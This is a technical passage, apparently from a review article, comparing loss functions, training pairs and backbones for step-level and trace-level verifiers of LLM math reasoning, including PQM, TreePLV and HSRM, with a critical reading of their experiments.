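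Dividing by $|C||W|$ gives every problem the same weight. With 64 traces per problem, a problem with 32 correct traces produces 1,024 pairs, while a problem with one correct trace produces 63. Without the division, the first problem would count about 16 times as much as the second. Lambert describes the same correction in InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human rankings of four to nine responses per prompt. Comparisons that share a prompt are highly correlated, and mixing them freely into the training data made the reward model overfit.

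A problem with only correct or only wrong traces provides no pairs, so HSRM and EORM skip it. With a strong generator, skipping these problems can discard much of the data. If each trace is correct with probability 0.99, all 64 traces are correct for about 53% of problems. The verifier also never trains on problems that the generator always fails.

### Margins and full rankings

The margin loss, or hinge loss, replaces the logarithm with a cut-off:

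$$\max\left(0,\;m-(s_i-s_j)\right).$$

With $m=1$, the four pairs above have losses of 0.3, 0, 1.2 and 0.3, for a mean of 0.45. The pair that is 1.6 apart exceeds the margin, so it no longer affects training. The Bradley–Terry loss never reaches zero, so it keeps pushing even well-separated pairs further apart, though more weakly as the gap grows.

A margin can also go inside the Bradley–Terry loss, as $-\log\sigma(s_i-s_j-m)$. According to Lambert, Llama 2 used this form, with larger margins for pairs where raters had a stronger preference. Llama 3 dropped the margin because its benefit shrank with scale.

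Listwise losses score a complete ranking instead of separate pairs. The Plackett–Luce model builds a ranking from the top down and picks each item from those that remain, with probability proportional to $e^s$. For items in the order $1,\dots,K$, the probability of the ranking is

$$P(1,2,\dots,K)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{s_j}}.$$

With two items this is the Bradley–Terry model. A loss called ListMLE minimises the negative logarithm of this probability.

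ListMLE needs a complete ranking, which correctness labels don't provide, so anyone using it has to invent one. For the four traces above, the order 1.2, 0.3, 0.5, −0.4 puts both correct traces first and has a loss of 2.09. Swapping the two correct traces in that order fits the labels equally well but raises the loss to 2.52. Training would push one correct trace above the other with no basis in the labels. Li and Zhu chose the tie-safe loss to avoid this, and it did better than ListMLE in their tests.

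### Scores without a fixed zero

Adding 5 to each of the four scores gives the correct traces 6.2 and 5.3 and the wrong ones 5.5 and 4.6. Every difference stays the same, so the tie-safe loss is still 0.447, and the hinge and Plackett–Luce losses don't change either. But the mean binary cross-entropy rises from 0.58 to 2.53, because the wrong traces now have predicted probabilities of correctness above 0.98.

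A short calculation shows what the ranking loss leaves open. Suppose that, given everything the verifier can see, traces $i$ and $j$ are correct with independent probabilities $\pi_i$ and $\pi_j$. A pair enters training only if exactly one of them is correct. The probability that it is trace $i$ is then

$$\frac{\pi_i(1-\pi_j)}{\pi_i(1-\pi_j)+\pi_j(1-\pi_i)}=\sigma\left(\log\frac{\pi_i}{1-\pi_i}-\log\frac{\pi_j}{1-\pi_j}\right).$$

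This has the Bradley–Terry form, so the expected loss is lowest when each score equals the trace's log-odds of being correct plus a constant $b_q$ that can differ between problems $q$. Binary cross-entropy leads to the same log-odds with $b_q=0$. Given enough data and a flexible enough head, the two losses would rank the candidates for a problem identically, so any advantage of the ranking loss has to come from limited data, limited heads or noisy labels.

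The constant doesn't affect best-of-N, because all candidates for a problem share it, but it can change which traces a fixed threshold prunes. Suppose the original four scores belong to one problem and the four shifted scores belong to another. A rule that stops every trace scoring below 1 would stop three traces on the first problem, one of them correct, and keep all four on the second, including both wrong ones.

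A threshold therefore needs separate calibration. One option is to fit a single curve on held-out traces that converts scores into probabilities of being correct. It fixes the average level and scale of the scores but can't remove constants that differ between problems. A safer option is to compare each trace with others for the same problem, for example by stopping the lowest-scoring quarter. Adding a pointwise term to the training loss, as DiVR does, also ties the scores to an absolute level.

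### What cancels with a frozen backbone

The simplest scoring head is linear. It computes $s=w\cdot\phi+b$, where $\phi$ is the vector of frozen features for a trace. For a pair, the intercept $b$ cancels and the loss becomes

$$\log\left(1+e^{-w\cdot(\phi_i-\phi_j)}\right).$$

This is logistic regression without an intercept, applied to feature differences. Since the backbone is frozen, one could compute the differences before training and fit $w$ with standard statistical software.

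We can write the features of trace $i$ for problem $q$ as $\phi_i=c_q+d_i$, where $c_q$ is the part that all traces for the problem share, such as its topic and apparent difficulty. The shared part cancels in the difference, so $\phi_i-\phi_j=d_i-d_j$. Suppose one feature measures difficulty and another measures evidence of an arithmetic slip. Pointwise logistic regression would put weight on difficulty, because traces for easy problems are more often correct. That lowers its loss but doesn't help choose among traces for the same problem. The ranking loss has zero gradient for the difficulty weight, so the head can learn only from the slip feature.

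When the verifier scores a new trace, the score includes the shared part $w\cdot c_q$, which adds the same amount to every trace for that problem. The ranking loss does not control this amount, which is one source of the constant $b_q$.

The cancellation is exact only for a linear head. In HSRM, the shared part passes through a Transformer and can change how the head processes everything else. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (Qu, 2026) relies on such an interaction. Its scorer is a small perceptron that receives frozen embeddings of the current state of a solution, a candidate next move and the goal, and is trained with a pairwise logistic loss on moves from the same state. Both moves in a pair share the same state and goal, so these would cancel with a linear head. The perceptron can instead learn that a move is good in one state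 and bad in another.

Unlike STEP, ReProbe and HSRM, this scorer combines a frozen backbone, a score for each candidate step and a ranking loss. But its role is narrower than a verifier's, because it scores structured operations instead of free text and only selects candidates for a separate, more compute-intensive verifier to check.

### Where the pairs come from

The same loss can teach very different things depending on the pairs. In the pen problem, the better and worse items could be any of these:

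| Source of pairs | Better item | Worse item | What the items share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next steps after the same prefix | 18 − 2 = 16 | 18 − 2 = 14 | the problem and lines 1 and 2 |
| A true step and a constructed false one | 6 × 3 = 18 | 6 × 5 = 30 | the problem |
| Steps within one trace | line 2 | line 3 | the problem and line 1, which both steps can draw on |
| Whole traces | a trace that ends at $16 | a trace that ends at $14 | the problem |

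Comparing alternative next steps from the same partial solution gives the clearest information about a single step, because the two solutions differ only in that step. He, Shen and colleagues (2024) build such pairs for their verifier, TreePLV, in *Advancing Process Verification for Large Language Models via Tree-Based Preference Learning*. They sample several next steps from a partial solution and estimate the continuation value of each from rollouts. They then extend the best step and repeat, building a tree. Two steps with the same parent form a pair if their estimated values differ by at least 0.375. This produced about 100,000 pairs from 6,000 GSM8K problems.

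The minimum gap removes many, but not all, of the pairs in which the apparent winner was just lucky. With eight rollouts per step, a gap of 0.375 means three more successes. Two steps that both have a true continuation value of 0.5 would differ by at least that much about 21% of the time. He and colleagues found that raising the minimum gap helped at first, but that performance fell at 0.5, which they attribute to the loss of comparisons between similar paths.

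TreePLV also trains on what comes after the two steps. He and colleagues complete the better step with a rollout that ends correctly and the worse step with one that ends wrongly. If the two paths separate at step $d$ and $s_t$ is the score after step $t$, the loss is

$$-\sum_{t=d}^{n}\log\sigma\left(s_t^{+}-s_t^{-}\right).$$

Only the term at $t=d$ compares alternative steps after the same prefix. The later terms push down the scores of every step on the failing path after that, including steps that follow validly from the ones before. So the verifier learns about continuation values at the branch, but mostly about final outcomes after it.

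Qu also compares moves from the same state, but takes the labels from a verifier that accepts or rejects each move. These pairs train the score to rank accepted moves above rejected ones, but not to rank two accepted moves by usefulness. An optional second loss therefore trains the score to match a multiple of the number of steps left on a successful path. This loss also gives the scores a fixed zero.

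Constructed errors train a verifier to judge validity more directly. *Deductive Beam Search* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trains a text encoder to score whether a step follows from its premises. It pairs a step from a reference solution with three false ones: the same step with a number in the calculation changed, a later step from the same solution, which comes too early, and an irrelevant step from another problem. After line 1 of the pen problem, "18 − 2 = 16" would count as a premature step because no line has yet established that the discount applies, although a label based on continuation value would mark it as good.

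Artificial errors can be easier to spot than real ones, so Zhu and colleagues add a second stage. They sample ten next steps from Llama 2 7B, take the one that lowers their verifier's score the most, and use it as the false step in place of the one with the changed number. This gives more realistic errors, but they don't check that the step is false. If the verifier gives a valid but unusual step a low score, the second stage reinforces the mistake.

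They print their margin loss as $-\sum_k\alpha_k(s-s_k'-m_k)$, where $s$ is the score of the true step, $s_k'$ that of false step $k$ and $\alpha_k$ a weight. This formula doesn't take a maximum with zero, so the margins $m_k$ would be constants with no effect on the gradient. They call the loss margin ranking, which suggests that they trained with the usual hinge.

When the pairs always share a prefix, the undetermined constant can differ for every prefix, not just for every problem. Scores are then comparable only among candidates for the same next step, which is how Qu uses them. But Zhu and colleagues multiply the scores along each partial solution and compare the products across a beam, where the prefixes differ. Their pairs do not train the verifier to make that comparison correctly.

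Pairs of whole traces are the easiest to collect because they need only outcome labels, but they give the least information about any one step. If a linear head averages the scores of all steps, the loss pushes down every step's score in a wrong trace by the same amount, whether the step is valid or not. The head can tell good steps from bad only because valid steps also appear in correct traces. A frozen left-to-right backbone helps a little. If two four-step traces share their first two steps, the hidden states for those steps are identical and cancel, so only the last two steps affect the loss. If one trace has five steps, each of its steps has a weight of one fifth instead of one quarter, and the shared steps no longer cancel completely.

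Names for such verifiers vary. Lambert uses "outcome reward model" only for a verifier that predicts each outcome separately, and classifies a model trained on correct–incorrect pairs as an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model.

### The ordering theorem behind PQM

Li and Li (2024), in *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, compare steps within one trace. Their verifier, PQM, is a fully retrained 7-billion-parameter language model that scores each step. They argue that steps in a trace have a natural order and that a PRM should learn it. In reinforcement learning, a Q-value measures how good an action is in a given state. Li and Li define the Q-value of step $t$ as the log-odds of its continuation value $v_t$ under an ideal generator:

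$$Q_t=\log\frac{v_t}{1-v_t}.$$

Ranking losses assume that after a correct prefix, the ideal generator is much more likely to write a correct next step than a wrong one. They also assume that the generator is more likely to reach the right answer from a correct prefix than from a wrong one.

Write $v_t^+$ for the probability of success from a correct prefix of $t$ steps and $v_t^-$ for the probability from a wrong one. Take two steps $n<m$, and let $p$ be the probability that a prefix which is correct at step $n$ is still correct at step $m$. Then

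$$v_n^+=p\,v_m^++(1-p)\,v_m^-,\qquad\text{so}\qquad v_m^+-v_n^+=(1-p)(v_m^+-v_m^-)>0.$$

Continuation values therefore rise along correct steps, because fewer chances to make a mistake remain. For wrong prefixes, let $r$ be the probability that the generator has recovered by step $m$:

$$v_n^-=r\,v_m^++(1-r)\,v_m^-,\qquad\text{so}\qquad v_n^--v_m^-=r(v_m^+-v_m^-)>0.$$

Values fall with each wrong step because fewer chances to recover remain. The value before the first step, $v_0$, is the average of the values after a correct and a wrong first step, weighted by their probabilities. A correct first step is much more likely, so $v_0$ is just below the value after a correct step and far above the value after a wrong one.

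Suppose the generator stays correct at each step with probability 0.9 and recovers from an error with probability 0.05. If $v_2^+=0.85$ and $v_2^-=0.10$, then $v_1^+=0.775$, $v_1^-\approx0.14$ and $v_0\approx0.71$. Log-odds increase with probability, so the Q-values have the same order. Write $Q_0$ for the log-odds of $v_0$. By the theorem, the Q-values of correct steps lie above $Q_0$ and rise from one correct step to the next, while those of wrong steps lie far below $Q_0$ and keep falling. For the pen trace, where two wrong lines follow two correct ones, this gives

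$$Q_2>Q_1>Q_0\gg Q_3>Q_4.$$

The proof assigns the same value to all correct prefixes of the same length, so its result holds on average but not for every trace. A valid line can be unhelpful. If the generator wrote "18 = 2 × 9" after line 2, the prefix would remain correct, but the generator might be more likely to divide by 2 than to subtract it. The continuation value would then fall instead of rising as it does in the theorem.

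### PQM's loss and its link to classification

To train on this order, Li and Li adapt the Plackett–Luce loss. Let $C$ be the set of correct steps $c_1,c_2,\dots$ in a trace and $W$ the set of wrong ones, and let $Q$ now stand for the verifier's scores:

$$L=-\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{t=0}^{|C|}\log\frac{e^{Q_{c_t}}}{\sum_{k=0}^{t}e^{Q_{c_k}}+\sum_{w\in W}e^{Q_w+\zeta}}.$$

Here $c_0$ is the start of the solution, with its score fixed at 0. The loss is lower when each correct step scores higher than the start, all earlier correct steps and all wrong steps. It also adds a margin $\zeta$ to the wrong steps' scores, so those scores have to be lower still.

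Suppose the lines of the pen trace score 0.5, 1, −3 and −4. Without a margin the loss is 0.63, and nearly all of it comes from the order of the start and the two correct lines. With $\zeta=4$, the wrong lines count as if they scored 1 and 0. The loss rises to 2.05, and most of it now comes from the gap between correct and wrong lines.

Fixing the starting score at 0 removes the freedom to add a constant. A score above 0 should then mean that the generator is more likely to succeed than when it began, whether the problem is easy or hard. This makes the score more useful for pruning than one with an arbitrary zero, but it still doesn't give the probability of success, which also depends on the problem's difficulty.

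Li and Li also prove that ordinary classification is a limiting case. One way to succeed from a correct prefix is to write only correct steps until the end. If the probability of each such step approaches 1, so does the product of these probabilities, and with it the continuation value of every correct step. If wrong prefixes almost always stay wrong, the continuation value of every wrong step approaches 0. In the limit, the values equal the 0-or-1 labels that binary cross-entropy uses as targets.

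Real generators can be far from this limit. A generator with a 95% chance of writing each step correctly completes ten more steps without error only 60% of the time. But the proof doesn't show that pointwise losses fail outside the limit. It covers hard labels, and a verifier trained with cross-entropy on final outcomes or soft rollout labels already minimizes its loss by outputting the continuation value. Li and Li object that cross-entropy treats each step independently. The loss does, but the network still takes the whole prefix as input when it scores a step. Their case for ranking is therefore stronger against hard step labels than against pointwise losses in general.

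### Where the ordering breaks down

Li and Li tested their assumption with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in place of the ideal generator. They sampled 32 continuations per step for 128 correct and 128 incorrect traces, each longer than six steps. Correct next steps and correct answers were more common after correct prefixes. Continuation values were generally above 0.5 for correct steps and below 0.15 for wrong ones, and they moved in the predicted directions along the trace.

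This supports the assumption for that model on those problems, but the test leaves out some difficult cases. Li and Li used only data from after the fifth step, because the model that labelled next steps was more likely to correct earlier errors itself, which would have made the labels misleading. The gap between correct and wrong prefixes is most likely to shrink after early errors that leave plenty of room for recovery. The near misses that Subhnil and colleagues describe would also weaken the assumption, because they stay recoverable at every tested prefix.

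Recovery also causes a problem in the training labels. PQM is trained on the Math-Shepherd data, which marks a step as correct if any rollout from it succeeds. In the invented counts for the pen trace, four of ten rollouts recovered after "18 − 2 = 14", so that line would count as correct. PQM's loss would then push the line's score above those of lines 1 and 2, even though its continuation value is less than half of theirs.

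Stricter labels move the problem to the steps after the error. Suppose line 3 counts as wrong and line 4 is "Wait, 18 − 2 is 16." Line 4 is valid and makes success almost certain, but the usual convention labels every step after the first error as wrong, so the loss lowers line 4's score. Li and Li know that these later labels are unreliable, so their main loss doesn't rank wrong steps against each other. They also tried a version that uses only the first wrong step, and accuracy changed fairly little, but neither version can reward a correction.

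This matters more for models that think at length before they answer, since they often revise their own work. HSRM has a frozen backbone and learns only from whole traces, but it shows a related effect. Li and Zhu compared reading the hidden states of the entire output with reading only those of the answer section that follows the thinking. On MATH problems, reading only the answer section raised within-problem AUROC from 0.67 to 0.88 with Qwen3-4B and from 0.67 to 0.74 with Qwen3-1.7B. Li and Zhu suggest that states during thinking may reflect a temporary mistake that the model later fixes.

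Scores that depend only on a step's position can also lower PQM's loss. In a trace of four correct steps, scoring every step 0 gives a loss of 1.20. Scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8 reduce it to 0.14, and a head could produce them just by counting lines. In traces with an error, every wrong step comes after every correct one, so scores that instead fall with position would satisfy all comparisons between the two groups. Comparing alternatives at the same step, as TreePLV does, avoids both shortcuts.

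How much it matters that scores rise over a trace depends on how they are used. Li and Li rate a trace by its lowest step score. In an error-free trace, this should be the first step's score, so extra steps bring no advantage. Rating a trace by its last score could favour longer traces, as could a search that compares a three-step prefix with a seven-step prefix.

A worked example from Li and Li suggests that PQM learns the gap between correct and wrong steps better than the order among correct steps. The solution has three correct steps followed by a sign error. The correct steps should score above the starting value of 0 and rise with each step, but they score −0.31, −0.05 and −0.07. The score then drops to −5.4 at the sign error. The probability from a PRM trained with cross-entropy falls much less at the same step, from 0.85 to 0.63.

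## Experiments that change only the loss or the backbone

In theory, a pairwise loss and binary cross-entropy (BCE) lead to the same ranking given enough data, so experiments are needed to find out whether a ranking loss helps a real verifier. The most useful experiments train verifiers that differ only in the loss, or only in the backbone, and test them on the same traces.

### One frozen backbone, three losses

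Li and Zhu compared losses for training HSRM, which scores whole traces. They changed only the loss, keeping the frozen generator (Qwen3-1.7B), the head and the stored hidden states the same. Each version chose one of eight traces per test problem. The table gives means and standard deviations over training runs with different random seeds.

| Data set | Loss | Accuracy | Within-problem AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
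| GSM8K | pairwise | 85.9% ± 0.6 | 0.718 ± 0.007 |
| GSM8K | ListMLE | 84.6% ± 1.4 | 0.694 ± 0.027 |
| GSM8K | BCE | 83.9% ± 0.5 | 0.687 ± 0.006 |
| MATH-500 | pairwise | 66.9% ± 0.9 | 0.620 ± 0.014 |
| MATH-500 | ListMLE | 66.7% ± 1.4 | 0.614 ± 0.016 |
| MATH-500 | BCE | 66.6% ± 2.2 | 0.587 ± 0.017 |

On GSM8K, the pairwise loss beat BCE by 2.0 points, or about 17 of the 819 test problems, which is several times the spread over seeds. Its lead over ListMLE was smaller than ListMLE's own spread. On MATH-500, the three accuracies differed by only one or two problems, far less than the spread. The pairwise loss had a more consistent advantage in AUROC, where it led BCE by about 0.03 on both data sets. Best-of-8 accuracy can stay the same when AUROC improves because it depends only on the top-scoring trace.

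The comparison is a fair test of the losses only if everything else was equal, and other results in the paper give some reason to doubt that. With the same generator and data set, the default version of HSRM has an AUROC of 0.72 on GSM8K in this comparison but 0.67 in a comparison of different heads. Its accuracy on MATH-500 is 67% in the loss comparison and 76% in the head comparison. Some part of the setup must have changed between the two experiments, and that change had a larger effect than the loss did.

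A likely reason for the GSM8K result is that BCE rewards a head for learning which problems are easy, while the pairwise loss mostly doesn't. With 32,000 training traces from only 500 problems, a head may pick this up readily. If this explanation is right, the BCE version should do relatively better when traces from all problems are pooled.

The two losses also weight the data differently, because ordinary BCE uses every problem and counts every trace equally. Training with BCE only on problems that have both correct and wrong traces, and weighting each problem equally, would show how much of the gain comes from this difference and how much from comparing scores.

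Simplifying the head changed accuracy little in most tests. Li and Zhu replaced HSRM's Transformer head, which shares information between steps, with a small network that processes each step alone and averages the results. This version has 0.4 million parameters instead of 2.1 million. On GSM8K, its accuracy was within 0.3 points of the Transformer's for all four generator sizes. On MATH-500, it was 1.7 points worse with the smallest generator and equal or slightly better with the other three. The hidden state at each step boundary already depends on all earlier text, so the head may gain little from sharing information between steps again.

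### PQM against cross-entropy on step labels

Li and Li compared losses on step labels, but they retrained the whole backbone. They started from DeepSeek-Math-7B and tested the verifiers on traces from three generators for MATH-500 and for GSM-Plus, a set of 2,400 problems designed to test robustness. These are the accuracies with 128 traces per problem:

| Data set | Generator | One random trace | BCE | PQM, margin 2 | PQM, margin 4 |
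|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 24.4% | 42.0% | 41.2% | 44.6% |
| MATH-500 | MuggleMath-13B | 18.4% | 37.0% | 35.0% | 39.0% |
| MATH-500 | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 37.4% | 39.8% | 51.4% | 47.8% |
| GSM-Plus | MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 48.0% | 61.7% | 66.0% | 65.2% |
| GSM-Plus | MuggleMath-13B | 43.2% | 62.2% | 65.6% | 65.5% |
| GSM-Plus | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 67.9% | 70.8% | 72.3% | 72.0% |

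The paper's headline result, an 11.6-point gain for Llama on MATH-500, is much larger than any other gain in the table. Part of it comes from the BCE verifier getting worse with more traces. With eight traces per problem, BCE reached 43.6% and PQM 47.6%. With 128 traces, BCE fell to 39.8%, barely better than picking a trace at random, while PQM rose.

For the two smaller generators on MATH-500, PQM scored from two points below BCE to three points above it, depending on the margin. A gap of 2.6 points is 13 problems out of 500, and the paper does not report how much scores vary between training runs. The gains for these generators on GSM-Plus are more convincing because they are between three and four points with either margin, on a test set almost five times as large.

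PQM also did better than BCE in beam search, where the verifier scores unfinished traces. With eight prefixes in the beam, PQM raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 17.2% to 31.6%, while BCE raised it to 26.4%. With Eurus-7B as the generator, accuracy rose from 19.4% to 29.2% with PQM and to 24.2% with BCE. PQM's lead of about five points in both cases suggests that the ranking loss improved the scores of prefixes as well as the choice among finished traces.

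Li and Li also trained verifiers with both losses on parts of the data and concluded that PQM learns from fewer examples. But with a quarter or half of the data, neither loss produced a working verifier. For MetaMath-Mistral-7B with 128 candidates, the traces these verifiers chose were correct 18–20% of the time, which is worse than picking at random. With three quarters of the data, accuracy jumped to 33.6% for BCE and 38.0% for PQM. The smaller runs may have ended before training had settled. Li and Li report that the training loss levels off only after about 200 updates, and a run on half of the data makes fewer updates unless it repeats the data.

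### What the margin contributes

Li and Li also varied the margin between correct and wrong steps in PQM's loss, using the 390,000 training traces shorter than 512 tokens. The table shows MATH-500 accuracy with 128 traces per problem. Its last row repeats the earlier BCE results, which used all 440,000 training traces.

| Margin | MetaMath-Mistral-7B | MuggleMath-13B | Llama-3-70B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
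| 0 | 36.4% | 28.0% | 46.6% |
| 2 | 43.8% | 37.4% | 50.4% |
| 4 | 44.6% | 37.4% | 48.2% |
| 8 | 44.6% | 38.8% | 46.0% |
| 16 | 39.2% | 35.0% | 39.0% |
| BCE | 42.0% | 37.0% | 39.8% |

Without a margin, the ranking loss scored 5.6 and 9.0 points lower than BCE for the two smaller generators. As in the pen trace, a moderate margin shifts the emphasis from the order of the correct steps to the gap between correct and wrong steps, which BCE also trains. So the results give little support to the idea that PQM works because it learns the full order of steps.

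Accuracy also fell at a margin of 16. Li and Li attribute this to the loss neglecting the order of the correct steps when the margin is so large, which would mean that this order matters after all. However, a large margin also changes the size of the gradients. Dropping the comparisons among correct steps while keeping a margin of 4 would test their explanation directly.

Training the verifier to also rank wrong steps in the order the theorem predicts made it worse. At a margin of 4, accuracy on the three generators fell from 44.6%, 37.4% and 48.2% to 40.2%, 34.8% and 46.0%. Li and Li attribute the drop to unreliable labels after the first error. A version that used only the first wrong step reached 40.8%, 38.6% and 49.8%, which is worse than the original for one generator and slightly better for the other two. The paper's results for this version are identical at margins 0 and 2 in all 15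 settings, probably because of a copying error.

### The sign error in the worked equation

Li and Li's full scores for the solution with a sign error help show what a larger gap means. The problem is to solve $x=\sqrt{11-2x}+4$, and the correct answer is 5. Step 4 should have $-2x$ on the right-hand side. The table gives PQM's scores as probabilities.

| Step | BCE | PQM |
|---|---|---|
| 1. $x-4=\sqrt{11-2x}$ | 0.916 | 0.424 |
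| 2. Square both sides | 0.882 | 0.487 |
| 3. $x^2-8x+16=11-2x$ | 0.848 | 0.482 |
| 4. $x^2-8x+5=2x$ | 0.628 | 0.004 |
| 5. $x^2-10x+5=0$ | 0.584 | 0.004 |
| 6. $(x-5)(x-1)=0$ | 0.489 | 0.002 |
| 7. The answer is 5 and 1 | 0.399 | 0.001 |

Both verifiers' scores drop most at the sign error, by 1.2 in log-odds for BCE and 5.4 for PQM. A rule that picks the step with the largest drop would find the error with either verifier. A rule that flags the first score below 0.5 would fail with both, since it would flag step 6 with BCE and step 1, which is valid, with PQM.

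PQM's drop is larger partly because of its loss. With a margin of 4, training keeps lowering a wrong step's score until it is well over 4 below the scores of the correct steps, while BCE has no such margin. The larger drop therefore doesn't prove that PQM's scores contain better information about where the error is, although it may make the error easier to find when other scores are noisy.

PQM's scores separate correct steps from incorrect ones less clearly in other solutions to the same equation. One solution expands the square incorrectly, writes $x^2-10x+21=0$, and gets a score of −1.28 for that step. The last step of a correct solution rightly rejects $x=1$ but scores −1.41, so any threshold that flags the wrong step also flags this one. Ranking the two solutions by their lowest step score still favors the correct one, because a later step in the wrong solution scores −3.64.

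Li and Li also report that the BCE and PQM verifiers put the steps in the same order in only 29% of test solutions, and never put all the candidate solutions for a problem in the same order. The second result means little without a comparison, because two verifiers trained with the same loss and different seeds would also be very unlikely to agree on the complete order of many candidates.

### A second test with the same labels

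Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) report a near-replication in *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*. Their verifier reads the steps in both directions, but they also trained ordinary left-to-right verifiers as baselines. They trained on nearly 400,000 traces from Math-Shepherd and tested on traces Li and Li had generated. They retrained three backbones with PQM's loss at a margin of 4, with BCE, and with mean squared error (MSE), a pointwise loss that penalises the squared difference between a score and its 0-or-1 label.

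The paper averages accuracy over sample sizes from 8 to 128 traces. Averaging those results again over the two data sets and three generators gives:

| Backbone | BCE | MSE | PQM's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rho-Math-1B | 34.1% | 36.4% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 45.7% | 48.0% | 48.4% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 45.5% | 48.5% | 47.0% |
| All three | 41.7% | 44.3% | 44.5% |

PQM's loss beat BCE in 17 of the 18 combinations of backbone, generator and data set. But MSE beat BCE in 16 of them, and its average gain was almost as large. MSE compares each score only with its own label, so a verifier can get most of the improvement over BCE without a ranking loss. PQM's loss did best with the smallest backbone, and MSE did best with the largest.

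The most direct check uses the setting where Li and Li found their largest gain, with DeepSeek-Math-7B as the backbone and 128 traces from Llama-3-70B-Instruct for each MATH-500 problem. Zhang and colleagues found 41.2% for BCE and 42.4% for PQM's loss, compared with the 39.8% and 47.8% that Li and Li had found at the same margin. The gap shrank from 8.0 points to 1.2, mostly because PQM scored lower.

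The studies also have conflicting results for the two pointwise losses. In the experiments by Li and Li, MSE with the same kind of labels did worse than BCE for two of the three generators on both data sets. One difference between the studies is the learning rate. Zhang and colleagues used $3\times10^{-5}$ for every loss, 15 times the $2\times10^{-6}$ that Li and Li list for their ablations. Losses differ in the size of their gradients, so using the same learning rate for all of them can favour one. A better comparison would tune the rate separately for each loss.

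The order of the losses changes again when the task is to find the first faulty step. Zhang and colleagues tested the Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B verifiers on the four parts of ProcessBench and report these F1 scores:

| Part of ProcessBench | BCE | MSE | PQM's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 37.8 | 50.7 | 43.0 |
| MATH | 37.7 | 21.1 | 28.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 13.3 | 8.1 | 9.5 |
| Omni-MATH | 26.0 | 5.4 | 14.0 |

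BCE did best on the three harder parts, even though the same backbone was worst at choosing traces when trained with BCE. This may be because finding the first faulty step requires a cut-off that works across problems, while choosing among traces doesn't. The worked equation shows how a cut-off can fail for PQM, since a valid first step scored below the starting value of 0. Each result comes from one training run, but chance is an unlikely explanation because the gaps on MATH and Omni-MATH are 9 and 12 points.

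### Changing the pretrained model

Li and Li also changed the backbone while keeping PQM's loss and a margin of 4. With 128 traces per MATH-500 problem, accuracy averaged over the three generators ranged from 35.0% to 46.7% across six backbones. The lowest and highest results both came from models with 1.5 billion parameters, Qwen2-Math-1.5B and its instruction-tuned version. Metamath-13B, the largest of the six, reached only 37.1%.

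The choice between BCE and PQM's loss made a smaller difference than the choice of backbone. With DeepSeek-Math-7B, the corresponding averages are 39.6% for BCE and 43.8% for PQM, a gap of 4.2 points, compared with 11.7 between the best and worst backbones. So a model's earlier training can matter more than its size or the verifier's loss. Verifier training updated all of these backbones. A frozen backbone can't make up for missing features this way, so the choice of pretrained model may matter even more when the backbone is frozen, but this experiment doesn't test that.

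When a verifier reads the generator's own states, the generator is the backbone, so the designer can't choose a different one. The designer can still choose which layers to read and at which positions.

### Which states to read

Li and Zhu trained HSRM separately on states from different layers of four Qwen3 generators. On GSM8K, verifiers could use states from a wide range of layers, but the upper ones generally worked best. The last layer was competitive, though in several cases a nearby layer matched or beat it. Li and Zhu use the last layer by default to avoid choosing one for each generator and data set.

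They also changed what the head receives, again with GSM8K and Qwen3-1.7B:

| Input | Parameters in the head | Accuracy | Within-problem AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last state of the trace, last layer | 2.1 million | 86.1% ± 0.4 | 0.691 ± 0.005 |
| State at each step, last layer | 2.1 million | 86.3% ± 1.1 | 0.714 ± 0.018 |
| State at each step, last four layers | 3.7 million | 86.9% ± 0.7 | 0.724 ± 0.009 |
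| Text and states from the last four layers | 4.8 million | 86.2% ± 0.6 | 0.707 ± 0.021 |
| Text only | 2.6 million | 82.2% ± 0.3 | 0.519 ± 0.009 |

A single vector from the end of the trace gave almost the full accuracy. Adding the states at the other step boundaries raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, although AUROC improved by 0.023. Most of the information useful for judging a finished GSM8K trace is therefore available at the last token. A verifier for unfinished traces can't rely on that token, so the result doesn't show that reading states at each step is unnecessary.

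The largest gap, about four points of accuracy, is between hidden states and text. With an AUROC of 0.519, the text-only verifier ranked traces for the same problem barely better than chance. But Li and Zhu trained its text encoder from scratch, so it had to learn both language and arithmetic from traces for 500 problems. HSRM's head uses hidden states from a model that had already learned both in pretraining. The experiment therefore compares pretrained features with features learned from scratch as much as it compares hidden states with text.

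Text contains enough information for a pretrained model to verify reasoning steps. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which takes only the text as input, does slightly better than HSRM on GSM8K and clearly better on harder problems. A fairer test of HSRM's input would keep its head and still use frozen features, but take them from a second pretrained model of similar size that processes the finished text. If that version did as well as HSRM, the generator's states would save computation but contain no special information about its mistakes.

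Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) also looked at individual layers in their study of code generation, *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*. They froze a CodeLlama model with 7 billion parameters and used it to write test cases for a Python function that appends an item to a list. A linear head read the hidden state after each new token and predicted whether the text so far was correct. When the head predicted an error, the program erased the last four tokens and regenerated them, up to four times per answer.

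The team measured the share of 800 requested test cases that were both correct and distinct. These are the means and standard errors over five runs:

| Verifier | Correct and distinct |
|---|---|
| Head on layer 27 | 0.714 ± 0.011 |
| Head on layer 3 | 0.700 ± 0.028 |
| Head on layer 31, the last | 0.688 ± 0.028 |
| Head on layer 25 | 0.672 ± 0.030 |
| Random scores | 0.663 ± 0.027 |
| No verifier | 0.660 ± 0.042 |

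Botta and colleagues conclude that an intermediate layer is more informative than the last one, and suggest that the last layer may be too specialised in predicting the next token. The idea is reasonable and agrees with HSRM's results, but these numbers support it only weakly. The gap between layers 27 and 31 is 0.026, with a standard error of about 0.030. The results also vary erratically between layers, with layer 3 ahead of the last layer and layer 25 close to random scores. Layer 27 was the best of eight layers in an earlier search, and picking the best of several noisy results tends to overstate its performance.

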